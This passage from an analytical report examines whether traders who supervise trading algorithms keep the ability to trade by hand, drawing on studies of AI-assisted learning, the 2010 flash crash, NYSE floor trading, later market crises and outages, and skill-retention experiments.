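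Working programmers reported something similar, though less dramatic, in a survey for *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026). They said that with AI they more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do and less often stepped through it to look for a fault. However, they reported almost no change in how much they found and fixed bugs. The survey recorded programmers' impressions of their own work and did not test how they would cope without AI.

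*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews experiments on learning with AI and finds effects ranging from clearly harmful to clearly helpful. In a trial with about a thousand secondary school pupils, Bastani and colleagues found that an ordinary AI tutor raised scores in practice sessions by 48% but lowered scores in a later exam without AI by 17%. A version that gave hints instead of answers did no detectable harm. Contractor and Reyes found that access to an AI assistant improved people's scores on a test without it, and most of the gain remained a week later. Those who gained most had used the assistant to explain ideas to them. Fan thinks the most likely explanation for the mixed results is that people learn when they do the thinking themselves, but notes that no trial has established this.

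A trading program is more like the tutor that gives answers. It does not explain to the recruit why it sold 2,000 shares at $49.98, or wait for the recruit to suggest a price first, which suggests that the discouraging results are more relevant. But the programming experiments lasted about an hour, while a supervisor has years to ask colleagues questions, change settings and see what happens. Some recruits will learn a good deal about the market that way, even if they never place an order.

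A trading firm may find it hard to tell which of its recruits can trade by hand, because it sees their results only with the program running. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles with the option of asking an AI for help, and then without it. Without the AI, those who had asked for help gave 3.42 correct answers a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. The people who asked may have been weaker at puzzles to begin with, but their scores with the AI had made them look better than they were without it.

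## Hand trading in the flash crash of May 2010

When American share prices collapsed and recovered on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, two groups of people traded by hand. One worked for market-making firms that normally left trading to programs. The other worked on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange, which still held some auctions by hand every day.

Shares had been falling since the morning, partly because of the European debt crisis. Shortly after 2:30 p.m., a fund's execution algorithm began to sell its 75,000 futures contracts, and within minutes prices were plunging. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies was down 998.5 points, a loss of about $1 trillion in market value, according to Leibowitz (2010), the exchange's chief operating officer. The index had fallen about 9% but closed only 3.2% down, according to the SEC.

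Staff at the futures and securities regulators reported in *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (CFTC and SEC, 2010) that about 86% of securities stayed within 10% of their 2:40 p.m. price, but some traded for a penny. The exchanges later cancelled 20,761 trades in 326 securities because they were priced at least 60% away from the 2:40 price.

### Market makers who fell back on trading by hand

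The regulators' staff published their final report in September 2010. They found that the market makers who fell back on trading by hand could handle only a few securities as volume rose nearly tenfold, according to a trade-press account, FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Nobody seems to have published how many firms did this, which securities they kept trading, or whether they made money.

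The tenfold rise probably refers to particular securities or minutes, or to a comparison with an ordinary day. Across the whole market, the CFTC and SEC counted about 5.7 million trades in the 20 minutes before 2:40 and 7.3 million in the 20 minutes after, a rise of 28%. But a trader who quotes by hand has to handle the volume in a few stocks, which may be far above the average.

These traders may have lost some of their skill, but people in full practice would also have had to narrow their focus. Corwin and Coughenour found that the exchange's specialists did so whenever they got busy. No amount of practice would have let four people quote 400 stocks by hand. Bad trades in the few securities the firms kept trading, such as trades at prices that were clearly too high, would be better evidence of lost skill, but no known study has looked for them. Lack of practice might also have reduced the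 number of securities a trader could handle, say from ten to five, and the regulators' finding is consistent with that too.

The traders also had poor information. For more than five minutes from 2:44 p.m., the New York Stock Exchange's quotes in 1,665 securities reached the market 5 to 20 seconds late or more, according to ForexLive's *CFTC-SEC Panel Issues Report on May 6 Flash Crash* (2010). If a share is falling by 20 cents a second, a quote that is 20 seconds old is $4 too high, and a trader who bids near that price will buy from sellers with newer data. Some firms also told the regulators they feared that a catastrophe had happened and they had not yet heard about it, and more practice at quoting would not have helped them find out.

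Many trading programs kept running during the crash. The CFTC and SEC examined the ten firms on each exchange that traded the most by having their quotes accepted. As a group, these firms traded even more this way after 2:40 p.m., although at least some large ones withdrew. A person quoting by hand therefore had to compete with algorithms, with bad data, during the busiest trading of the day.

The limits of human speed are enough to explain why these market makers covered so few securities, so the episode gives little evidence about whether their skill had faded. It does show that some automated firms in 2010 had people with the screens and permission to trade by hand. Many of those people had probably learned to trade before programs did most of the trading, and a firm today may have fewer people with that background.

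### How the New York Stock Exchange kept hand trading in use

More is known about the exchange's floor, because Beunza and Millo had been visiting it since 2003. At that time, a specialist ran a call auction, collecting brokers' orders in a share and setting one price for all of them. A former specialist described it as something like crowd control. If three brokers each wanted to sell 200,000 shares, he would tell them to calm down, show them how few buyers there were, and look for more buyers.

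A hypothetical example shows why pausing automatic trading can help in a crash. Someone wants to sell 5,000 shares at any price. The only offers to buy are for 1,000 shares at $60, 1,000 at $59, and any number at a penny, which is a stub quote. A program that matches orders immediately will sell 3,000 of the shares for a penny each, and the seller will get $119,030 in total. If the exchange instead pauses for 30 seconds and somebody finds enough buyers at $56, the seller will get $280,000 for the 5,000 shares.

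From 2007, regulation required the exchange to respond to orders within a second, but a manual auction could take 30 seconds. The exchange first tried running programs and specialists side by side, but this did not work because orders had often traded elsewhere by the time a specialist matched them. The exchange's share of trading fell from 78% in 2003 to 27% in 2009, although faster and cheaper rivals would probably have taken much of that business anyway.

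In November 2008, the exchange introduced a system that gave people and programs separate times to trade. Programs traded during normal hours, while people held auctions at the opening and close, in special situations and in crises. Beunza and Millo call this "blended automation". It requires the exchange to maintain both a data centre and a trading floor.

The daily auctions kept the routine in use, and Beunza and Millo compare them to an army's peacetime training. The auctions also paid well, bringing in as much as 70% of specialists' income under the earlier system, so specialists had a good reason to stay competent at them. Specialists also had some practice in real crises, because the exchange repeatedly switched to manual trading after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in 2008.

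The switch to hand trading depended on price thresholds that the exchange called liquidity replenishment points. When a share's price moved past its threshold, automatic trading in that share paused or slowed, and the designated market maker could hold an auction. Meanwhile, the exchange showed a price at which nobody could trade immediately, and other exchanges and brokers were free to bypass it.

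For most of the day, the designated market makers supervised algorithms. In 2009, Beunza and Millo watched one of them work in front of six screens. No broker came to talk to him for an hour. He said he used to watch the sequence of buying and selling until he felt "this is it", and he pointed to his belly. Now his algorithm bought for him whenever a share moved more than three dollars from its average price.

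The market maker's rule preserved one conclusion from his years of trading by hand, but not the judgement behind it. A share that has dropped three dollars may be a bargain if the cause is a large seller in a hurry, but it may drop another ten if the cause is trouble at the company. He could presumably still tell these cases apart some of the time. A recruit who inherited the algorithm would know the three-dollar rule but might not know when to ignore it.

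Designated market makers accounted for only 9.5% of trading on the exchange in April 2010, according to its owner, NYSE Euronext (2010). The exchange could run with little human judgement on a normal day, and the crash the following month tested whether that judgement was still available.

### What the floor achieved

The New York Stock Exchange did not have to cancel any trades made on its main market, while other exchanges cancelled about 15,000. Beunza and Millo took this comparison from a letter to the SEC by Kissane (2010), a senior lawyer at NYSE Euronext, and the regulators' figures support it. The 15,000 excludes another 4,903 trades cancelled by NYSE Arca, an electronic exchange with the same owner.

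| Exchange | Trades from 2:40 to 3:00 p.m. | Cancelled trades | Cancelled per 10,000 trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Stock Exchange | 1,039,233 | 0 | 0 |
| NYSE Arca | 1,110,765 | 4,903 | 44 |
| Nasdaq | 2,052,647 | 12,306 | 60 |
| BATS | 1,177,318 | 1,094 | 9 |

The rates are approximate, because about 12% of all the cancelled trades took place shortly before or after those 20 minutes.

Beunza and Millo argue that Arca's cancellations confirm the value of the floor, since Arca had the same owner and brand but no floor traders. But nearly 83% of the securities with cancelled trades did not trade on the New York Stock Exchange at all, according to the CFTC and SEC, so its floor traders could not have made bad trades in them. Most were exchange-traded funds, baskets of investments that trade like a single share, and almost all of those had their main listing on Arca.

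That leaves 56 securities with their main listing on the New York Stock Exchange in which an exchange later cancelled at least one trade. None of those trades took place on the New York exchange itself. The difference is much smaller than 15,000 to zero, but it is still a good result for the exchange.

BATS had no trading floor either, and its rate of cancellations was less than a sixth of Nasdaq's. The CFTC and SEC thought the rate might be lower because BATS did not refresh stub quotes after somebody traded on them. If so, a simple rule prevented many trades at absurd prices without human judgement.

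The other main piece of evidence is the share price of Procter & Gamble. According to Beunza and Millo, it fell to about $39 on other exchanges but only to $56 on the New York Stock Exchange. The SEC put the larger fall at about 37%, which implies a starting price of about $62. The New York price therefore fell about 10%, close to the fall in the Dow, and looks far more sensible.

No exchange cancelled any trades in Procter & Gamble, because even $39 was less than 60% below the earlier price. Trades at $30 would have stood too. The lack of cancelled trades in New York therefore shows only that the exchange avoided the most extreme prices. A better comparison would measure how far each exchange's prices strayed in every share that several of them traded.

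### Judgement or a pause

Beunza and Millo credit the people on the floor. When Procter & Gamble's shares began to fall, brokers ran to the market maker's post and conferred. They knew of no news that could justify the drop. A trader who was there said the market makers had to remember that "what's happening everywhere else is not real". This is a good example of market feel, because somebody had to disbelieve the price on the screen and work out a better one.

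Other evidence suggests that floor traders had enough time to trade by hand. Procter & Gamble reached its threshold at 2:45:52 p.m. and its lowest price on any exchange 83 seconds later, at 2:47:15, according to *"Flash Crash" on May 6, 2010* (2011). Accenture reached its threshold 104 seconds before it traded for a penny. Index futures had already begun to recover by then, which would have been a useful clue for anyone on the floor watching them.

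3M, the industrial company, reached its lowest price at 2:45:47 p.m., almost five minutes before it reached the threshold for a trading pause, so the pause did not stop its fall.

People are also unlikely to have exercised this kind of judgement very often. On a normal day, about 50 shares would reach one of the exchange's thresholds, but on the day of the crash the thresholds were triggered more than 70,000 times. If every trigger had led to a 30-second auction, the auctions would have taken 583 hours in total. Even 100 market makers working without a break could have held only 6,000 auctions in half an hour.

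Most of the triggers must therefore have caused only a pause. The CFTC and SEC counted more than 200 securities that had at least one pause longer than a second in the half-hour from 2:00 p.m., and about 1,000 in the half-hour from 2:30. One auction in each of those 1,000 would have taken about eight hours of work in total, which 17 market makers could have done in half an hour. To do it in the worst five minutes, the exchange would have needed 100 market makers. So people might have looked properly at many of the affected shares once, but nobody has published how many they did look at.

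A pause in trading can help even if nobody interprets it. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange that traded the index futures stopped trading for five seconds at 2:45:28 p.m., and the price then rebounded. Nobody had to go to a trading post or decide what the futures were worth, although traders elsewhere may have used the time to think. This is only one case, though it comes from the market at the centre of the crash, and the price might have rebounded anyway.

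The CFTC and SEC thought the trading pauses probably explained why the New York Stock Exchange had no cancelled trades, and did not mention human judgement. Unlike other markets, the floor also had market makers with a duty to commit their own money. An exchange executive credited this duty for the better price in Procter & Gamble. A trader of average skill who has to stay in the market may do more good than an expert who is free to leave.

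The pause, the auction, the duty to trade and the traders' judgement all operated together, so the exchange's overall record cannot show how much each contributed. Records of how each pause ended would help. If shares that were auctioned by hand reopened at better prices than similar shares whose pauses expired, that would be evidence of skill. Without such a comparison, the trading in Procter & Gamble is a believable example of human judgement, and the rest of the record is mainly evidence that slowing down helps.

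### Orders that went elsewhere

The pauses may also have made matters worse on other exchanges, which kept trading the same shares. Critics whom the CFTC and SEC did not name in their report argued that brokers sent orders elsewhere instead of waiting, which left fewer buyers in the market as a whole.

For example, an investor might want to sell 1,000 shares of Procter & Gamble. New York shows a price of $56, but nobody can trade at that price yet, so the broker's program sends the order to another exchange and sells at $39. The investor gets $17,000 less than at the New York price, and the bad trade counts against the other exchange.

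Defenders of the thresholds said the pauses attracted more buyers, who absorbed some of the selling. The exchange's overall market share rose to 26% between 2:30 and 3:00 p.m., from 21% on earlier days, according to figures from Kissane that Beunza and Millo quote. The regulators' count of trades, which covers a different period and set of securities, also shows a rise, from about 12% of all trades in the 20 minutes before 2:40 to about 14% in the next 20.

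These averages make it unlikely that orders moved away from New York in general, but they do not rule out that this happened in a few shares for a minute or two, when it would have mattered most. However, New York did not trade most of the securities with cancelled trades, so the thresholds cannot have directly caused the bad trades in them. Those securities are therefore not evidence for or against the floor.

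The halts that American exchanges adopted after the crash largely avoid this problem, because they apply on every exchange at once. Beunza and Millo worried that the halts might also remove the exchange's ability to switch to an auction by hand, which would leave people on the floor with less to do.

### Who told the story

Much of the evidence for human judgement comes from people with a stake in floor trading. The exchange's lawyer supplied the comparison of cancelled trades, its executives explained the result, and one of its traders described the scene at the post. Beunza and Millo also interviewed people at rival exchanges, former SEC economists and academics, but neither these people nor the researchers saw what happened on the floor that afternoon. Beunza and Millo list two interviews at the exchange in 2010 and ten more over the next three years, which gave its staff plenty of time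 to settle on a flattering account.

Beunza and Millo quote Stephen Wunsch in support. Wunsch, who worked for another exchange, thought manual trading had allowed the floor to check whether prices were reasonable. But he was also a critic of the rules that had pushed American exchanges towards automation, so he was not neutral. Beunza and Millo had a view of their own too, having already argued in a 2011 review for Foresight, written with two colleagues, that automation was eroding informal norms and human judgement.

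There were also reasons to distrust human discretion. In 2003, the SEC accused specialists of trading ahead of their clients and of freezing the system that matched small orders automatically. The specialists replied that they froze it because they could not complete an auction while prices kept moving. The thresholds later made such interruptions official, but specialists no longer decided when to start one.

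Even if the floor's traders deserve all the credit Beunza and Millo give them, most traders who supervise algorithms don't trade by hand every day, as the floor's traders did. Many of those on the floor had also traded by hand all day until a few years before the crash. Beunza and Millo doubted that a few short periods of hand trading a day would be enough to train the next generation.

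## Hand trading in later market crises and outages

On 24 August 2015, the market makers on the New York Stock Exchange's floor had to open well over a thousand stocks by hand in a falling market. Many of the stocks opened late, even though the market makers ran auctions every day, as they had at the time of the flash crash, and were about as well practised as any hand traders in American shares.

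### Late openings on 24 August 2015

Nasdaq and NYSE Arca opened their stocks electronically at 9:30 a.m., when trading was due to start. By 9:35, the New York Stock Exchange had opened only 38% of its companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and by 9:45 it had opened 86%. These figures come from an SEC staff note reproduced in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. One company took about 28 minutes to open, according to the broker Instinet's analysis *Man vs Machine* (Comerford, 2015). Every Nasdaq company in the index opened within a second.

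According to Comerford's figures, the extra time before IBM opened roughly doubled the number of shares traded but changed the price by only 25 cents. At 9:30, about 114,000 shares could have traded at $143.75, and sellers wanted to sell another 142,000. The stock opened just after 9:35 at $144.00, and about 228,000 shares changed hands.

Comerford tested whether people set better opening prices than programs by measuring how far prices moved between the opening and 10:00. A well-chosen opening price should need less correction.

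| Day in 2015 | Average move, Nasdaq stocks | Average move, New York stocks |
|---|---|---|
| 24 August | +1.01% | +1.49% |
| 25 August | −1.56% | −1.14% |
| 26 August | −1.01% | −0.87% |
| 1 September | +0.53% | +0.30% |

New York did worse on the most difficult day, 24 August, and better on the other three. Comerford thought the advantages of human involvement were hard to identify. But the comparison probably understates the floor's performance on 24 August. The most heavily traded S&P 500 fund hit its low by 9:35 and was back above its opening price by 9:40, so a stock that opened at 9:35 started near the bottom and had further to rise. The comparison may overstate the floor's performance on the other days, because a stock that opens late has less time to move before 10:00.

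The exchange's own rules contributed a lot to the delays. Its systems stopped market makers from opening a stock electronically if the price had moved too far or the volume was unusually large. On 24 August those limits ruled out electronic opening for 1,753 securities, or 58% of the total, according to the exchange's proposal to change them, published in the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2016). Market makers also chose to open some other stocks by hand.

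If 100 market makers had shared the 1,753 securities equally and spent a minute on each, the last ones would have opened at about 9:48. At twice that speed, they would have opened at about 9:39, still very late by Nasdaq's standards. The market makers' speed therefore limited how early all the securities could open, and it mattered because the rules kept programs from doing the work.

The market makers put 6.4 times as much of their own money as usual into the opening auctions, according to *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility* (Wilson, Pearson and colleagues, 2016), a report by the exchange. Many other market makers said in interviews for the report that they wanted to buy more but could not. They blamed their firms' automatic risk limits, restrictions on short selling, and trading halts that kept them from hedging. They also feared that exchanges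 would cancel their trades. Firms that withdrew in a crash have an obvious reason to blame the rules, but more skilled traders would have faced the same obstacles.

### How the delays affected funds

A market maker in an exchange-traded fund normally values the fund by adding up the prices of the shares it holds, which is hard when many of those shares have not opened. About 37% of exchange-traded products fell by 10% or more that day. Of 1,278 trading halts in all securities, 1,058 were in 327 such products, and 80% of the products had none, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*.

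Wilson and colleagues argued that the late openings were at most a secondary cause. Their example was a large fund that held only Nasdaq stocks. All of those stocks opened at 9:30, yet the fund traded well below the value of its holdings until 9:37. The exchange was defending itself, but the argument is good. It shows that funds could be badly mispriced without any late openings, but it doesn't rule out that late openings harmed other funds.

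The delays had a clearer effect on the S&P 500 index. The index used each New York stock's Friday closing price until that stock opened, so the published index fell by only 5.2% at its lowest, while the value of the shares in the main S&P 500 fund fell by 8%. A 7% fall in the index would have stopped trading in all American shares for 15 minutes. The floor's late openings probably prevented this halt, although nobody knows whether it would have helped.

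The exchange responded by automating more of the work. It proposed that on volatile days market makers could open a stock electronically if its price was within 8% of the previous close, whatever the volume. On 24 August, that would have left 573 securities to open by hand instead of 1,753. A filing that the SEC (2016) published the following August refers to the changes as "recent amendments", so the exchange adopted them. It still left people to open the stocks with the largest gaps in price or volume, which is the division of work that Bainbridge warned about.

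### When the trading floor closed in 2020

The New York Stock Exchange closed its floor on 23 March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic, and trading continued electronically. Designated market makers worked remotely. Floor brokers, who trade for clients, could not trade, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange’s Trading Floor* (2020).

Markets were in turmoil when the floor closed, so comparing the weeks before and after would reveal little about the floor's effect. Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch (2025), in *Does Floor Trading Matter?*, therefore used difference-in-differences. They measured how trading in New York stocks changed when the floor closed, and subtracted the change in similar stocks that had never had a floor. For example, if the average spread rose from 10 cents to 14 in New York stocks and from 10 cents to 13 in similar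 Nasdaq stocks, the method would attribute one cent of the increase to the closure.

They found that spreads widened in New York stocks relative to the others and that pricing errors grew. A pricing error is, roughly, a temporary gap between a share's price and what it is worth. *Not so fast, robots* (2023), a press release from Roesch's university, the University at Buffalo, reports that these errors increased by 2 to 6%. At that rate, a typical error of 10 cents would have become 10.2 to 10.6 cents. So the floor made a small but measurable difference, and electronic trading kept working without it.

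Brogaard and colleagues then used two partial reopenings to work out why the floor mattered. The first, on 26 May, let floor brokers talk to one another again. About 80 returned, a quarter of the usual number, but no market makers did, according to SIFMA's *The NYSE Trading Floor Reopened* (2020). The second, on 17 June, brought back some market makers, who could run auctions by hand again. They still could not accept spoken bids and offers, according to Markets Media's *NYSE Trading Floor Opens Second Phase On June 17* (2020).

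Brogaard and colleagues concluded that people who meet in person pass on valuable information that algorithms lack. Roesch gave another reason in the press release, that clients can allow a broker some latitude in how to trade. A supervisor who had to take over alone at a screen, with strict instructions about what to sell, would have neither advantage.

### Contrary evidence from the closing auction

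Hu and Murphy (2020), in *Vestigial Tails?*, found that the closing auction, which sets each share's final price at 4:00 p.m., went better without the floor. Ordinary investors had to enter their orders by 3:50, but floor brokers could add, change or cancel orders until ten seconds before the close. The exchange published estimates of the closing price and volume before the auction, but left out the brokers' orders until 3:55.

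While the floor was closed, these estimates became much more accurate. At 3:55, the published volume was 84% of what eventually traded, up from 56%. The gap between the estimated and final prices shrank by about 31%. Hu and Murphy measured these changes relative to Nasdaq, and the changes disappeared when the floor brokers came back.

An accurate estimate at 3:55 does not guarantee a good final price. In a later version of their paper, Hu and Murphy also reported that price changes in New York's closing auctions were more likely to reverse afterwards than those on Nasdaq, which suggests that New York's final prices were somewhat inaccurate. They thought evidence from the closure supported the view that the floor's rules were responsible.

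The two studies can both be right if the floor helps during the day and does harm at the close. Hu and Murphy suggested that the brokers' privileges at the close might partly subsidise firms that also have to quote prices all day. But Roesch said the floor's closure had also worsened the quality of auctions, so the studies seem to disagree to some extent.

Hu and Murphy's objection to the brokers' privileges, though, has little to do with how well the brokers trade. If the exchange leaves a third of the orders out of its estimates, the estimates will be poor even if the brokers are highly skilled.

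Neither study provides much evidence about traders who supervise algorithms. The people on the floor had practised regularly until Friday 20 March, so their skills had no time to fade before the closure. The closure therefore shows how losing practised people affects a market, but not how people's skills change when they stop practising.

### What the returning traders did

As evidence that its floor was useful, NYSE reported that floor brokers did more than 27% of the trading in each of two delayed opening auctions on 26 May 2020, the day the first brokers returned. The auctions were for shares of the car rental company Hertz and the airline LATAM, after regulators had halted trading in both. Clients apparently wanted people to handle these difficult cases. But NYSE chose the examples, and volume does not measure how well the brokers traded.

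Market makers left the floor again for four weeks around the New Year and came back on 25 January 2021. NYSE's *DMMs Return to the Floor (and to Auctions)* (2021) says that after they returned, auctions following trading halts produced prices closer to those of the next two minutes. This may not reflect human judgement, because the exchange measured each gap as a percentage of the stock's trading range for the day, and markets became more volatile just as the market makers returned. A gap of 20 cents is 10% of a $2 range but only 4% of a $5 range, so the auctions could look better even if the gaps in cents stayed the same.

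The other evidence from 2020 comes from options trading at Cboe, an exchange that also closed its trading floor. Cboe acknowledged that some customers had been unable to complete their riskiest and most complex orders with its electronic tools, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Will U.S. exchange trading floors still be relevant post-coronavirus?*. It planned to reopen the floor, but also to build electronic tools that would do the same job. For these customers, at least, trading through people was still useful, and closing the floor took away tools and access rather than skill.

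### Inexperienced staff in the sterling crash of 2016

The floor traders were experienced in their home market, but when the pound crashed shortly after midnight in London on 7 October 2016, staff in other time zones were handling much of the trading. *The 2016 Sterling Flash Episode* (Noss, Crowley-Reidy and Pedace, 2018), a summary of research at the Bank of England, reports that the pound fell by nearly 10% against the dollar in about 40 seconds and recovered most of the loss within ten minutes.

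In BIS's *Report on sterling "flash event" released by the Markets Committee* (2017), central bankers attributed the fall in sterling to several causes, including the time of day and heavy selling by firms that needed to hedge options. They also said that some staff knew less about which algorithms suited the market conditions, and that this appeared to have amplified the fall. This is unusually direct evidence about people who work with algorithms, but it concerns their skill at choosing an algorithm, and a supervisor could be bad at that and good at trading by hand, or the other way round.

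The full report described these people as "staff less experienced in trading sterling, with lower risk limits", according to Business Insider's *Inexperienced traders and electronic trading systems helped caused the pound's 'flash crash'* (2017). Because they had less skill and less authority, it is difficult to separate the effects of the two. The description also doesn't suggest that they had lost a skill, since they may never have traded sterling much.

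Noss and colleagues estimated that the imbalance between buy and sell orders could explain a fall of about 1% to 3%. That could account for the pound's 1.8% fall in the first 15 seconds, but not the much larger fall that followed. One possible reason for the larger fall is that market makers withdrew, partly because the staff on duty had lower limits and less appetite for risk. Another is that an automatic pause in sterling futures removed a price that some market makers relied on. The researchers said it was difficult to weigh these explanations.

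The market was disrupted for longer than the 40 seconds. The FCA's *New data sheds light on sterling flash crash* (2018) covers 21 minutes and about 30,000 trades in derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the exchange rate. Dealers cut their trading from a normal £32 million a second to £0.2 million. The normal figure is an average for the whole day, so it exaggerates the fall at an hour when trading is always quiet. The quiet hour does not as easily explain the other signs that dealers withdrew. Banks' spreads were 60 times their usual size, and dealers managed to hedge only 31% of their trades with clients. Other firms, including hedge funds and high-frequency traders, made up 98% of the market instead of the usual 35%.

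Nobody could have done much good by taking over by hand in 40 seconds, but in 21 minutes an experienced dealer with a high limit might well have bought pounds cheaply and slowed the fall. The FCA's data do not show whether any dealer tried, or which trades people made by hand.

### The dealer who may not say yes

The slow telephone price came on 3 February 2025, when news about American tariffs was moving currencies sharply. A client blamed it on unskilled dealers, while Lambert blamed missing risk limits. It is hard for a client to tell from the call which explanation is right.

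Suppose a client wants to sell $100 million. A good dealer can work out a price in five seconds but needs permission to take on more than $10 million. The dealer rings the head of the desk, who rings a risk manager, and the answer takes two minutes. By then the market has moved, so the dealer must work out a new price and may need to ask again. The client waits a long time and gets a poor price, as might have happened with an unskilled dealer who had a limit of $200 million.

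Lambert described two kinds of firm where this could happen. Some do not want to quote for more than a million at a time, but are happy for a client to trade 100 million in pieces of one million. At others, some dealers would love to take on more risk but lack the limits, or are not allowed to because a machine manages the risk. He also thought dealers were afraid of losing money and firms had forgotten the value of someone who would hold a position through a bad period.

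Lambert had been a dealer himself, which gave him reason to side with the dealers, and he didn't name the client or the bank. The client had telephoned because the spreads on the screen seemed "unrealistic", but Lambert thought wide spreads might have been sensible in such a market. So the story is weak evidence about this bank, whichever explanation one prefers.

The explanation that traders lacked authority has more support in other episodes. Market makers gave it for their behaviour in August 2015, and central bankers mentioned low limits in their account of the sterling crash. There is less testimony about lost skill in these episodes, but traders are much less likely to tell an interviewer that they had forgotten how to trade than that their limits were too low.

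Banks generally record dealers' calls, so they could settle the matter for individual cases by comparing when a dealer arrived at a price with when somebody approved it. The problem would probably be skill or information if most of the delay came before the dealer had a price, and authority if most of it came afterwards.

The two causes can also reinforce each other. A dealer who isn't allowed to hold a position for more than a minute doesn't learn how to manage one, and a bank has good reason to refuse a high limit to a dealer without that experience. Raising limits on the morning of a crisis would then be dangerous, because dealers could take risks they had never learned to handle.

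### When the exchange itself fails

In all these episodes, traders still had somewhere to trade. When an exchange fails, a trader who can trade by hand also needs another market and someone to trade with. In an older case, one April, a technical fault disrupted trading in Eurodollar futures, which are contracts on interest rates, on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME)'s electronic system, Globex. According to WatersTechnology's *The Human Factor*, traders in the exchange's pit quickly solved the problem by open outcry, calling out their bids and offers. The exchange already had a pit and traders to use it, so nobody had to revive an old skill.

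When the New York Stock Exchange suffered an outage on 8 July 2015, other exchanges took over its trading electronically. Total trading in the affected stocks stayed within its normal range for the year, according to the SEC (2016). Spreads widened, but investors could still buy and sell without phoning anyone.

CME's failure in November 2025 was much worse. A cooling fault at a data centre near Chicago stopped the exchange's futures and options markets on the evening of Thanksgiving, according to Doherty, Almeida and colleagues in Bloomberg (2025). Trading stopped in stock, bond, commodity and currency products, according to Reuters' *Global futures reopen after exchange operator CME suffers multi-hour disruption* (2025). TechRepublic's *Global Futures Reopen After CME Suffers Data Center Cooling Failure* reports that some services were down for more than 11 hours.

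At least one non-bank currency market maker withdrew its prices altogether, according to Risk.net's *CME futures outage caused FX spot pricing problems*. *CME to Resume Trading, but the Outage Left Brokers ‘Flying Blind’* (Chepkova, 2025) describes how some brokers kept quoting prices to clients from their own internal data. Many other dealers were reluctant to trade without live prices, according to The Financial Express. Energy traders in Asia reported making deals by telephone, according to the market news site Invezz (2025), which gives no figures and says pricing became guesswork.

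The telephone deals are the clearest case of people trading by hand in this outage. These traders lacked a reference price. A dealer might normally take the futures price of oil and add or subtract a few cents for a particular delivery. With the futures frozen, the dealer has to estimate the whole price. If the estimate is 50 cents a barrel too high, a dealer who buys 100,000 barrels at that price overpays by $50,000. Market feel should improve the estimate, but no known account records how good the telephone prices were or whether the dealers who set them usually supervised algorithms.

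Some traders may also have been unable to get a deal processed. Clearing firms, which guarantee and process trades, had to turn clients away, according to *Chicago data centre outage forced clearers to turn away clients* (Clancy, 2025). Many people could wait, because the outage fell on the day after an American holiday. On a busy day, more traders would have urgently needed to hedge positions, and the outage would have been a better test of their skill.

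### Outages in 2026

Two exchange failures in late 2026 caused problems that skill in trading by hand could only partly have solved. On 15 October, a network fault at Nasdaq disrupted data feeds for American shares, although share prices rose that day, according to Holloway's *Nasdaq network disruption hits US equities data feeds* (2026). On 25 November, a technical fault led Intercontinental Exchange to close some of its futures markets and some markets in privately negotiated contracts. It told customers they would have to reactivate their unfilled orders in those markets, which were no longer working, according to a notice in Pingoru's *Intercontinental Exchange* (2026).

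A trader who missed that notice might have thought that an order to sell 500 contracts was still pending when it was not. The pilot studies suggest that tracking pending orders is the first skill supervisors will lose, but even a trader in perfect practice would have needed this message. In October, the FIX Trading Community recommended common practices for how exchanges, brokers and clearing houses should report outages (Jakubowski, 2026, *FIX Trading Community sets standards for market outage communications*).

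The best recent example of people facing a manual process they had never learned is the Microsoft Outlook outage of November 2026. A trader in Hong Kong in their twenties told Butcher, in *Without emails, junior traders had a horrible experience of forgotten processes last Friday*, that brokers began to fax their trade confirmations. The trader had to check the expiry dates of options two or three times. Faxes had once been routine, and a former head of currency trading at Deutsche Bank recalled that typing errors in them could lead to wrong trades.

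This account comes from one anonymous trader and concerns paperwork rather than pricing. The trader apparently coped by working slowly and checking everything. Some of the more complicated trades stopped because, the trader said, nobody wanted to fax the settlement terms.

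## Whether practice keeps the skill and how to test for it

A firm that wants its supervisors to be ready to take over from an algorithm could have them practise trading by hand. No known study has tested this with traders. The closest experiments simulate industrial control rooms, where operators also have to carry out procedures they rarely use.

### Half an hour of practice

For *Is there one best way to support skill retention*, Frank and Kluge (2018) taught 240 engineering students to start up a simulated wastewater plant. The students had three or four minutes to open valves and switch on heaters in the right order, and the researchers measured how much purified gas the plant produced. The first session took two hours. A week later, three-quarters of the students had a refresher of about half an hour. A week after that, everyone had to start the plant without help.

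There were three kinds of refresher. Students in the practice group started the plant four times and could use the manual. The skill test group had one attempt, after reading that a small town's water supply depended on them. The symbolic rehearsal group did exercises, such as filling in missing steps and putting steps in order, without running the plant.

The researchers also used three versions of the task. The table shows average production in the final session as a percentage of production at the end of training.

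| Version of the task | Practice | Skill test | Symbolic rehearsal | No refresher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps in a fixed order | 63% | 37% | unclear | 25% |
| Last steps depend on a temperature | 28% | 39% | under 1% | 5% |
| Two sequences at the same time | 68% | 33% | 34% | 9% |

(The article's training figure for the unclear entry looks like a misprint.)

Without a refresher, the students lost most of the skill in two weeks. The percentages exaggerate the loss because they compare a student's first attempt in the final session with the best of four attempts in training. But this exaggeration affects every group, and practice helped a lot in two of the three versions. In the version that depended on a temperature, the gap in production between practice and the skill test could easily be due to chance, and the students who had practised made fewer mistakes. Practice may have worked better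 than the test partly because it gave students four attempts instead of one.

Symbolic rehearsal, such as an online quiz about the emergency procedure, would be the easiest refresher for a trading firm to arrange, but it was also the least reliable. Even practice didn't work for everybody, since at least one person in every group produced nothing in the final session.

These students were beginners, and a veteran who traded by hand for ten years would presumably forget much more slowly. Also, unlike starting a plant, selling a large position has no correct sequence of steps. The experiments are therefore most relevant to establishing the true position, where a supervisor must check several records in turn, and less relevant to judging how fast to sell.

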